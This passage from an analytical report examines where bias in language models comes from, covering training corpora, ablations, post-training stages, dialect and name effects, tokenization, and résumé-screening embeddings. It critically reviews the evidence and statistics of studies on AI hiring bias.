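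Chance accounts for some of these differences. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models trained on the same text, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, and their scores on the 72 pairs about physical appearance varied by 19 points. Each of the 25 recipes had only one model, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two recipes could easily be due to chance. The fall of 7 points probably isn't, though the models in the two experiments differ in size.

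The narrow range of the scores is more informative than the ranking. The recipes include corpora with very different filters, such as C4's list of forbidden words, yet every model favoured the stereotype more than half the time. We would expect this if the associations are spread through most web text rather than supplied by a particular source. However, an untrained model can also score above or below 50%, which weakens this evidence.

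### Tracing an association through post-training

The OLMo 2 models' scores hardly changed during post-training. Post-training may have left the associations alone or replaced them with others of similar strength. Yahia and colleagues tried to find out which had happened using activation patching, a technique that locates where in a model a piece of information affects the output.

It takes three runs. In the first, the model processes a pair of sentences normally while the researchers record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers representing the group, such as "Italy", so that the model no longer gets a clear signal about whom the sentence describes. Its preference for the stereotype usually weakens. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the original activations. The share of the lost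 preference that returns shows how much that activation matters:

share recovered = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

For gender, the small OLMo 2 model's normal preference was 0.241, measured as the average difference in log probability between the two sentences. Noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the first layer's activations for the group reversed 70% of that drop.

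The noise removed only 40% of the preference in that case, so most of it didn't depend on a clear signal about the person's gender. The stereotyped word may have been more likely in that sentence whoever it described, or the noise may have left some information intact. Race scores look more trustworthy on this point because noise removed 54% to 85% of the racial preference in the three model families that had post-trained versions.

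Yahia and colleagues then inserted activations recorded from a base model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. The other model's activations restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own, with differences of at most 0.024 in the share recovered at the group's position in the first layer. Post-training had apparently left the representation in place.

The strength of the preference changed modestly and in no consistent direction. The gender preference rose by 8% in OLMo 2 and stayed about the same in Llama 3.2. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. Racial preferences fell by 2 to 4% in all three families, within the margin of error.

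These results seem to conflict with those of Thaler and colleagues, who studied different models and found that they wrote mostly about men before post-training and about women far more often afterward. But Yahia and colleagues looked mainly at internal bias, through activations and sentence probabilities, while Thaler and colleagues looked at bias in finished text. A model can learn to write about a woman when asked to describe an engineer and still associate engineers with men. The models in the patching experiment all had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

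### Hateful pages or ordinary text

Most of the evidence so far can't show whether a model's bias comes from the racist and sexist pages in its training data, though people often blame them. The embedding studies used ordinary web text, which includes some hateful pages. The correlation that Yahia and colleagues found has the same limitation, because hateful and harmless sentences count equally toward a PMI score. A correlation can show that a model's preferences match the word patterns in its corpus, but not which pages are responsible, or even that this corpus was the cause, since other English text has many of the same patterns.

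Hateful pages are an unlikely source of the most common associations. Suppose that 0.3% of the sentences in the invented corpus came from pages promoting hatred, the share of such pages that Mendu and colleagues found in FineWeb. About one of the 300 sentences linking "engineer" with "he" would then come from a hateful page, and deleting it would leave the score at 1.58 bits.

This reasoning fails for a group that ordinary pages rarely mention, because a few hostile or pornographic sites could supply much of what a model learns about it. It also fails for insults and slurs, which are concentrated on hateful pages. The answer may therefore differ between a stereotype about female engineers and one about a small ethnic minority.

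Separating the two explanations properly requires an ablation, in which researchers remove one kind of text, train the model again and see what changes. This is very expensive with a large model, so Trhlik and colleagues used small ones, which took about 30 hours of processor time to train instead of 500. They trained them on the BabyLM corpus, a collection of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Classifiers labelled 3.4% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these sentences and agreed with the label for the vast majority. Some were openly racist or sexually degrading.

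Researchers trained a model on the full corpus and on three altered versions. Dropping all the toxic sentences significantly reduced bias, as measured by a combination of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but made the model slightly worse at language. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences made it worse at language by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. The toxic sentences therefore contributed to the bias, because the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the improvement.

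In the third version, a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias only a little. If abusive wording were the problem, rewriting should have worked about as well as deletion. The harm may come from what the sentences claim or imply about people, which a change of tone doesn't remove. Trhlik and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the rewriting model added its own biases.

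Toxic sentences probably mention women and ethnic groups more often than average, so deleting them also removes many mentions of those groups. The comparison version lost non-toxic sentences chosen without regard to whom they mentioned, so the study doesn't separate the effect of removing toxicity from the effect of removing those mentions. A stricter test would have removed non-toxic sentences about the same groups.

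The same researchers also tested ordinary stereotypes. For every sentence containing a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, such as "she is an engineer" for "he is an engineer". This enlarged the corpus by about 59% and clearly reduced bias. Adding the same number of random duplicates reduced bias only a little. Four more runs from different random starting points gave similar results.

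This is the best evidence that ordinary text causes bias. The researchers deleted nothing, so every toxic sentence remained, some in two versions, yet bias fell once men and women appeared equally often in each context. In another run, a language model swapped references to race as well as gender throughout the corpus, and bias fell further.

Both kinds of text therefore contribute, at least in small models. Ordinary text is probably the larger source of links between gender and occupation, because there is so much more of it. There is less evidence on race, because the gender-swapping experiment didn't test it and the deletion experiment used a combined score.

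An ablation shows what happens when researchers remove particular text from a particular model's training data, but these models differ from hiring tools. They learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and they were trained on 100 million words, while commercial models are trained on trillions. The toxicity label also covers swearing and insults unrelated to race or sex. Trhlik and colleagues found that small models respond to bias-reduction methods much as the older language model BERT does, but they recommend confirming promising results on larger models.

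None of these experiments involved a hiring decision. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure which of two sentences a model rates as more probable, and the sentences usually describe a person without giving any background. Thaler and colleagues came closest to recruitment with the sentence opening "I hired a/n [occupation] who is", but it measures the gender the model gives an imaginary employee. A hiring tool receives a page or more of facts about a real applicant, which could outweigh a weak association or give it more ways to affect the result. Earlier research cited by Trhlik and colleagues found only a limited correlation between such bias scores and bias in practical tasks. A model that strongly links engineers with men might still give identical scores to two engineers' résumés that differ only in the name.

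## What training after the web-text stage changes

Post-training is one reason two such résumés might get the same score. Researchers distinguish internal bias, a difference in how a model represents people, from output bias, a difference in what it decides or writes about them. Post-training works on a model's answers. Developers can see whether the answers improve, but they can't easily see how the associations behind them have changed. Output bias can therefore fall while internal bias stays the same, and it can also appear where the base model showed none.

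### How each stage could affect decisions about people

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The model trains on requests paired with good answers and learns to predict the answers token by token. The set for OLMo 3 has about 2.1 million pairs. If a request for a story about an engineer is paired with a story about a woman named Maria, training on that pair makes the model slightly more likely to write about a woman in response to similar requests. Training on answers in which a model refuses to judge people by race could likewise affect how it assesses résumés, even if none of those answers is about hiring.

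Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better. OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The model can learn any consistent difference between the two, whether or not anyone intended it. In the preference data for the older OLMo 7B, Thaler and colleagues found an average gender imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Such a difference could arise even if nobody rated the answers for gender balance.

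In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts what human raters would like, or from a program that checks answers, such as solutions to math problems. The last stage of OLMo 3's training used tasks that a program can check. Such tasks rarely involve judging people, so any change in how the model treats people would be a side effect.

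Post-training seems to reduce open hostility. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models praised the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

### Stories about workers at each stage

OLMo 3's developers released a copy of the model after every training stage, so outsiders can see where a change occurs. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four copies of the 7-billion-parameter version write 19,200 short narratives about invented workers in 15 occupations. Each prompt gave the worker's occupation and said whether they had been to university, and for half the narratives it also gave their gender. For the other half, a separate language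 model read the finished story and classified the worker as male, female or unclear. It was right 90.5% of the time on stories where the researchers already knew the gender.

When the prompt left gender open, the odds that the model would write about a woman were higher after every stage than in the base model:

| Model after | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
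|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Post-training made women more common in the stories but did not remove the stereotypes about who does which job. Multiplying the odds of a woman (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) by 3.14 would raise a 50% chance to 76%, but a 5% chance only to 14%, so an occupation that starts out heavily male stays mostly male. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Across all the copies, the odds of a woman were eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

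The steady rise in the table is less certain than it looks. The three intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence for a further increase after fine-tuning is weak. The largest jump, from the base model to the fine-tuned one, may be partly due to a change in the prompt, as in the study by Thaler and colleagues.

The base model also differed from the one Thaler and colleagues studied, which wrote mostly about men. Gadhia and colleagues compared its output with American employment statistics for 84 occupations and found that it overrepresented women in nearly all of them. The two models were trained on different corpora, and Gadhia and colleagues' prompt explicitly invited the model to make up a name and gender. Either difference could have affected the results, but they show that a base model trained on web text doesn't always default to men.

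The fine-tuning data mentions women slightly more often than men, but the difference is far too small to explain why the odds more than doubled after fine-tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" occur 2.41 million times and male words 2.24 million times, a surplus of 7.7%. Mentions of the 15 occupations would suggest a shift in the opposite direction, since most of them are predominantly male.

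These counts don't rule out the fine-tuning data as the cause. Gadhia and colleagues labelled the occupations in users' requests, whereas fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to reproduce the answers. A few thousand stories about women among those answers could change how the model writes stories while hardly affecting a count over the whole dataset. Checking this would require counting characters by gender in the story-writing examples alone.

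Stories with a stated gender are closer to hiring, because most résumés carry a name. Post-training made the content of such stories about men considerably more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, with no statistically significant increase after the later stages. Women appeared more often, so counting female characters would not reveal that their stories gained less variety than men's.

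### Hiring choices before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested hiring directly, using artificial candidates for 177 occupations. Each profile explicitly stated the candidate's race, gender and disability. Across ten pairs of base models and their post-trained versions, post-training increased women's advantage by 396% and Black candidates' advantage by 413%.

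The percentages are so large because the base models' preferences were tiny. On the scale Wang and colleagues use, those preferences correspond to selecting women about 3% more often than otherwise identical men before post-training and 13% more often afterwards. Black candidates' advantage over white candidates grew from about 2% to 10%, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to about 8%.

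The base models showed little bias, but they also barely responded to qualifications. Their choices were close to random, so the lack of bias doesn't show that they were fair or that post-training created the bias. Post-training roughly tripled or quadrupled the weight the models gave to every qualification, so it may also have revealed preferences the base models already had. This can't be the whole explanation, because if post-training had only revealed the usual associations from web text, we would expect the models to favour men and white candidates.

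Wang and colleagues looked for the source in the safety-related part of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. Gender came up in 5.8% of these examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The gap was wider in examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability was 34% less common than gender and 40% less common than race. A model might learn to favour the groups that are often defended in its training data. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model's data and only three groups, which are quite likely to fall into matching orders by chance.

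In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten recent models a vacancy and two career profiles and asked whom to call back. They signalled race and gender through names and age through graduation dates, which is closer to what a real application contains than stating these traits outright.

Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues traced this shift in the OLMo models to supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that most improved their use of skills and job history. Developers can't simply skip that stage, because without it the model evaluates applicants poorly.

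Post-training may also explain why hiring gaps have reversed since GPT-3.5, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

A model can do well on a test of prejudice because it has no prejudice, or because it has learned how to answer such tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4 directly in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, with questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. When the text gave no basis for deciding, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time.

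The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models an indirect test, adapted from one that psychologists use on people. The model receives a list of words and must write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. If half the words concern weddings and half concern offices, the score is:

bias = share of Julia's words about weddings + share of Ben's words about offices − 1

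A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete split along stereotypical lines. Suppose there are seven wedding words and seven office words. Julia gets six wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the other wedding word and the other five office words. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or 0.58.

On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes that Bai and colleagues tested. In one example, GPT-4 had to pair words with "black" or "white". It paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

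The same models also made stereotyped choices. After writing short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a job as a secretary and the white one for a job as an executive. The bias shrank when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time. This suggests that hiring tools may show more bias when they rank candidates against each other than when they score them separately.

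But these choices are artificial. The model has to divide two jobs between two people with little other information, while a recruiter has their qualifications. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the decisions to mirror the word test. They also report that each additional point of word bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. They measured this by having GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, so the word list it had just written may have influenced the decision. They tested no base models, so the study can't show whether post-training weakened or strengthened the associations.

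*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 before and after post-training. The base model gave biased answers to 49.6% of direct questions about whether "black" went with guilt, weapons and other negative ideas. Post-training cut this to 8.1%. But on an indirect word test, where 50% would be neutral, the share of biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

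Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the double meaning of "black" and "white". Activations in a smaller Llama 3 model suggested that the post-trained version interpreted the words as colours, while the base model kept both meanings. If the model doesn't register that a question is about race, it may not apply what it has learned about avoiding racist answers. A simpler explanation is that many of these answers weren't about race, since English has long used black for gloomy and sinister things. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial.

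When the word test used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's score was 38.5%, meaning it linked the negative words more often with the white names. This figure is more relevant to hiring because résumés contain names. The colour explanation doesn't account for GPT-4's job recommendations, though, because GPT-4 also steered applicants with Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names towards lower-status jobs.

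### Looking for bias inside the model

Word tests are still tests of output. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tried to measure internal bias by finding out how a model represents a person's competence. They took sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and others typical of a beginner, and recorded the model's activations for both sets. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in the space of activations:

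**e** = average activations for expert sentences − average activations for novice sentences

To score a new text, they took the activations **h** at its last token and measured how far these extend along that direction:

expertise score = **h** · **e** / length of **e**

To test whether this score affects hiring decisions or only correlates with them, Fuentes and Mueller added a multiple of **e** to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model was deciding. Researchers also edit activations this way to remove bias. The models were two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3. They answered yes or no to 111 résumés for an IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, each suggesting a different combination of race and gender.

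| Share of candidates hired | Pushed towards novice | Unchanged | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The expertise direction clearly can affect hiring decisions, but it is less clear whether a model normally relies on it. In Llama 3, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones, and pushing the model along directions for adaptability and collaboration also changed its decisions.

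If applicants' race or gender changed their expertise scores, a learned association could lead to a rejection through those scores. The main text of the paper reports that internal signals in the hiring task differ between demographic groups even though hiring rates don't. The appendix contradicts this, reporting no significant differences by race or gender in either hiring rates or expertise scores. The smaller Gemma model hired 46.8% of the Black women and 50.5% of the Black men, a difference of four résumés.

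The best evidence for internal bias without output bias comes from a separate experiment, in which users asked questions about work and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman." Expertise scores varied more between groups than the reading level of the answers did, but according to the caption of the main figure, the differences by race and gender were not significant. Fuentes and Mueller report significant gaps within particular professions, but they compared several groups across 20 professions and three models, so some gaps would appear by chance.

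Income was the exception. Users who said they had a low income tended to get simpler answers than those with a high income. Base models didn't show this gap consistently, so post-training seems to have introduced it. Post-training also generally raised expertise scores but mostly left the groups in the same order. This fits the finding by Yahia and colleagues that stereotyped representations persist after post-training in small models.

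### Hidden or overridden

Post-training may hide a learned association or override it, and these results are consistent with either explanation. If it hides the association, the model learns to avoid prejudiced answers when a question is obviously sensitive, but the association can still affect other answers. If it overrides the association, the association stays in the network but has too little influence on realistic decisions to matter.

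The word tests support the first reading, as does the order of occupations in OLMo 3's stories. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the second, since post-training moved decisions towards women and Black candidates when applicants came with qualifications. However, "override" overstates what happened in some of these models, because a model that selects women 13% more often than otherwise identical men has replaced one output bias with another.

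One result from Wang and colleagues complicates both readings. When a profile left out work experience, post-trained models marked down women by about 6% and Black candidates by about 5%, which offset part of their advantage. The models may rely on assumptions about a group when they know little about the person. But post-training introduced this penalty, so it isn't simply an association learned from web text.

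A better test would vary how obvious an applicant's race or gender is. The same résumé could state it, suggest it with a name or hint at it only through a club or a turn of phrase. If post-training hides associations, decisions should turn against women and Black candidates as the clues become subtler, because the model no longer detects a sensitive case. If post-training overrides the associations, the gap should stay near zero throughout. Base models would need the same test, with a few worked examples in the prompt so that their choices aren't close to random.

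Fuentes and Mueller cite research in which later fine-tuning brought back behaviour that post-training had removed. As another check, an experimenter could fine-tune a post-trained model on invented hiring records in which race and gender make no difference, then test it again. If a gap between groups returned, it would point to a hidden association, since the model couldn't have learned it from the new records. Employers who adapt a model to their own records may be running a less controlled version of this experiment.

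Evidence from inside the model would have to show both that the name affects the model's representation of competence and that this representation affects the decision. Fuentes and Mueller established the second link but not the first. Their sample was also small, with 111 résumés per group and a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points on each group's hiring rate. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 9,000 résumés per group, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Comparing each résumé with its own copy under another name would require fewer.

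## How details on a résumé trigger learned associations

A learned association can affect a hiring decision only if something in the application triggers it. Few American or British résumés state the applicant's race or gender, but nearly all contain details that suggest them.

### What a résumé gives away

The first name is usually the clearest clue to a person's race or gender. Surnames are less reliable. Nguyen suggests a Vietnamese family, but Williams barely helps distinguish Black Americans from white Americans, because 48% of Americans with that surname are Black and 46% are white (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*). Pronouns listed after a name state a person's gender directly. Indirect clues include a women's college, a historically Black university, a club for Latina engineers, a second language and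 a home address in a segregated city.

Word choice can also be a proxy for gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research by Parasurama and Sedoc, who found that women were more likely to use words such as "cared" and "volunteered" on their résumés, while men were more likely to use words such as "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with hiring outcomes.

Software can easily delete a name or a list of languages from a résumé, but clues in ordinary sentences are harder to remove. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much these clues reveal about an applicant's background. They wrote 20 de-identified résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and added short passages about community work, activities and interests. The passages suggested an Anglo-Australian, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, some obviously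 and some subtly. They then asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, to name the applicant's background or answer that they couldn't determine it.

On average, the models named the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right about the most explicit clues, but their accuracy on the subtlest ones ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. These rates depend on how Chen and Xiao wrote the clues, so they don't measure how often a model could identify a real applicant's background. Still, deleting names and languages from a résumé may not hide that background.

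A model that can identify someone's background won't necessarily treat them differently because of it. When the models scored the same résumés against a job description, any effect shared by the minority groups was under 0.13 points out of 100. But every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most of the models shortlisted everyone, so a test with borderline candidates would be more likely to reveal any gap.

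### Writing style and dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, also called African American Language. They paired each of 2,019 tweets in the dialect with a standard English version that had the same meaning. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words. They repeated this with unmatched tweets, because people who use the dialect may also write about different subjects. They tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

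When the possible words were occupations, the models linked speakers of the dialect less with jobs in general. They linked the dialect most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and most weakly with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly linked to the dialect tended to have lower prestige, though the strength of the link explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

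The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group, but all negative when it only contained text in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and found that training on human feedback improved the associations with the named group but had no clear effect on those triggered by dialect.

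The researchers tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with added noise, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English couldn't adequately explain the results. They suspect that the prejudice comes from web text, which includes parodies of Black speech, and that it persists because filters and human feedback target only open racism. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a model on different text.

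Newer models still rate writers of African American English as less hireable. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 15 short introductions, each written in two varieties of English. The models judged the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often, on average, when the introduction was in African American English. All 19 showed a gap, and it was statistically significant for 14 of them.

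Names had the opposite effect in a separate experiment. The models judged people with Black names hireable 3.1 points more often than people with white names and identical biographies, and the difference was again in the same direction for all 19 models. Törnberg suggests that post-training has corrected for names, which auditors can easily check, but not for dialect.

We would expect roughly this pattern if post-training only hides associations, since dialect is a subtler clue to race than a name. But dialect can also make a text look informal, so a model with no racial associations might still mark down an introduction containing "ain't" and "gon'". Adding an informal version in standard English would have helped separate the two explanations.

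Another experiment gives some evidence against the idea that models hide their associations. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and laziness. Telling a model which dialect it was reading made its ratings more biased. If the model were hiding its associations, its ratings should have become less biased, because naming the dialect makes race more obvious.

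Bias also grew when the models rated both versions side by side instead of separately, although this increase wasn't consistent across other Llama models. The increase fits the earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that GPT-4's choices were less biased when it assessed one person at a time.

The evidence on jobs is more limited. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports that dialect made little difference when three models chose between two jobs for a speaker. When the models could name any job, they suggested musician and construction worker more often for speakers of African American English, and teacher, counsellor and journalist more often for speakers of standard English. The experiment used only 15 pairs of sentences.

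None of these texts was a résumé, and few people write a résumé in dialect. Hofmann and colleagues worry more about screening tools that process applicants' social-media posts.

### Common and rare names

Names appear on nearly every application, and some are easier for a model to process than others. Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens. Its vocabulary is limited, so common names tend to get their own token while rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, "Emily" may be a single token, while "Emilee" may be split into "Emi" and "lee".

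In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one of them. Among 7,469 of the more common names, that was true of 47.2% of white names and 46.4% of Asian and Pacific Islander names, but only 17.6% of Black names. The share ranged from 64.8% for white men's names to 12.1% for Black women's names.

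Length explains some of this. According to *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), Black first names average 6.48 letters and Asian ones 4.40, and longer names are more likely to be split. But after Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for length and for how common each name was, a Black name's odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times those of a white name. The rest of the gap may reflect how often each name appears in training text, which they couldn't observe. Men's names had 3.36 times the odds of being a single token that women's names had, as we might expect if web text mentions men more often.

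A model could still treat split names and whole names alike. To find out, Nayeem and Rafiei made 200 pairs of names matched on race, gender, length and frequency, with one name in each pair a single token and the other two or three. They read off the probabilities that a model gave to various adjectives partway through its layers, before it produced an answer, and calculated:

score = sum of (probability of each adjective × its weight)

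In a prompt about a fellowship, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. The scores differed systematically between names that had their own token and names that were split into several. These differences appeared in prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending, and in all eight combinations of race and gender. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting a name caused the differences, since names with their own token may also have appeared more often in training.

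In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small open-weight models choose which of two names best fitted the blank in sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025." The models tended to choose more popular names, but the number of tokens a name was split into made no visible difference. Three of the five models in the main analysis leaned towards white names, and the other two leaned very slightly away from them.

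This was a weak test of the effect of splitting names into pieces, because every name was among the 500 most popular for its gender in the 1980s or 2010s. The order of the two names also affected the choice more than anything about the names did, a common problem when a model has to pick one of two options. How often a name appears in training text seems more likely to matter than how many pieces it has, but the two are so closely correlated that neither study separates them.

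### How a name can move a candidate across a cut-off

When a tool ranks résumés by similarity, a small effect of a name can decide who gets through. The tool compares the embedding of each résumé with that of the job description, which often comes with an instruction such as "retrieve resumes that satisfy the requirements". It sorts the résumés by cosine similarity and keeps only those above a cut-off, which may be a score or a number of candidates.

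The name has its effect when the model converts the résumé into an embedding. Each number in the embedding can depend on every token in the résumé, so changing the name may slightly shift all the numbers even though the qualifications stay the same.

Suppose the payroll accountant's résumé scores 0.812 under the name Emily Williams and 0.806 under the name Latoya Williams, and the cut-off is 0.81. Only Emily passes, although the scores differ by less than 1%. The name wouldn't change the outcome for a candidate far enough from the cut-off, such as one who passes with 0.850 or fails with 0.780.

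Only people near the cut-off are affected, but there can be many of them. Suppose that scores for résumés with white names follow a bell curve with an average of 0.780 and a standard deviation of 0.030. The cut-off of 0.81 is one standard deviation above the average, so 15.9% of these candidates pass. If Black names lower every score by 0.006, the cut-off is 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average, and 11.5% pass. This small difference in scores removes more than a quarter of the Black candidates who would otherwise have passed.

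A shift of 0.006 would be a large effect for a name. In the models that Wilson and Caliskan tested, résumés from the right occupation scored 0.0437 higher on average than those from other occupations, so the name in this example matters about a seventh as much as having worked in the right field.

### Wilson and Caliskan's experiment

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three are based on the language model Mistral 7B, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a further-trained version of E5-Mistral. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupational groups: chief executives, marketing and sales managers, other managers, human resources workers, accountants, engineers, secondary school teachers, designers and sales workers.

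The researchers put each of 80 names at the top of every résumé, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, all with the surname Williams. They scored each version against the job descriptions for its own occupation, making more than three million comparisons. They averaged the cosine similarity over ten wordings of the instruction to reduce the influence of any one wording.

For each job description, they selected the top 10% of résumés. A chi-square test then checked whether two groups were equally represented among those selected. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each pair of groups:

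| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

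The widely quoted 85% is therefore a share of statistical tests. It doesn't mean that 85% of the selected résumés had white names, or that a white applicant would beat an equally qualified Black applicant 85% of the time. People who quote it often treat it as a share of résumés, and the researchers' own summary for the Brookings Institution makes that mistake easy. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with white men's. In the experiment, the models significantly favoured white men's names in all 27 tests, but they could still have selected many Black men. A smaller problem is that 8.6% and 6.3%, in the first row of the table, don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27.

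A statistically significant gap can also be tiny. Each of the 133 accountants' résumés appears under 80 names, which makes 10,640 versions. Selecting the top 10% for each of the 99 accounting jobs gives about 105,000 selections. If a test pools all of these, even a split of 50.4% to 49.6% is statistically significant. Some of the actual gaps may be much larger, but the share of significant tests doesn't measure their size.

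Whether white or Black names were favoured depended on how common the white names were. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in Dolma as the Black men's names, to mirror the relative sizes of the two populations in the United States. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names about as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

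A preference for common names may therefore explain much of the main result. That preference would still hurt Black applicants if their names are rarer. But a population 5.5 times as large could have a greater variety of names, so each name would not necessarily be 5.5 times as common.

The word counts are also rough. The count for "May", one of the white women's names, includes the month, and the count for "Kenya", one of the Black women's names, includes the country. The Black men's names include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which might trigger associations with Muslims rather than with Black Americans. That could partly explain why Black men did so badly.

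Wilson and Caliskan also shortened the résumés to a name and a job title, so that the name made up more of the text. The share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63.0% to 85.2%, but all of the increase was in tests that favoured women. White names were favoured in 62.9% of the tests on race and Black names in 33.3%. A name seems to have more effect when the résumé contains little else, but the effect is not always in the same direction.

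The results also didn't follow stereotypes about who does which job. All three tests that favoured women used GritLM, and one was for engineers, a group in which only 15% of American workers are women. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models generally favour white and male names instead of having separate associations for each occupation. The reversal with equally common names weakens this conclusion for race. Still, a link between "engineer" and "he" in web text evidently doesn't guarantee that an embedding model will rank female engineers lower.

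These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones such as the Qwen3 embedding models that Chekin and colleagues use. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested embedding models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families, but on the wording of job advertisements rather than résumés.

### The wording of the job advertisement

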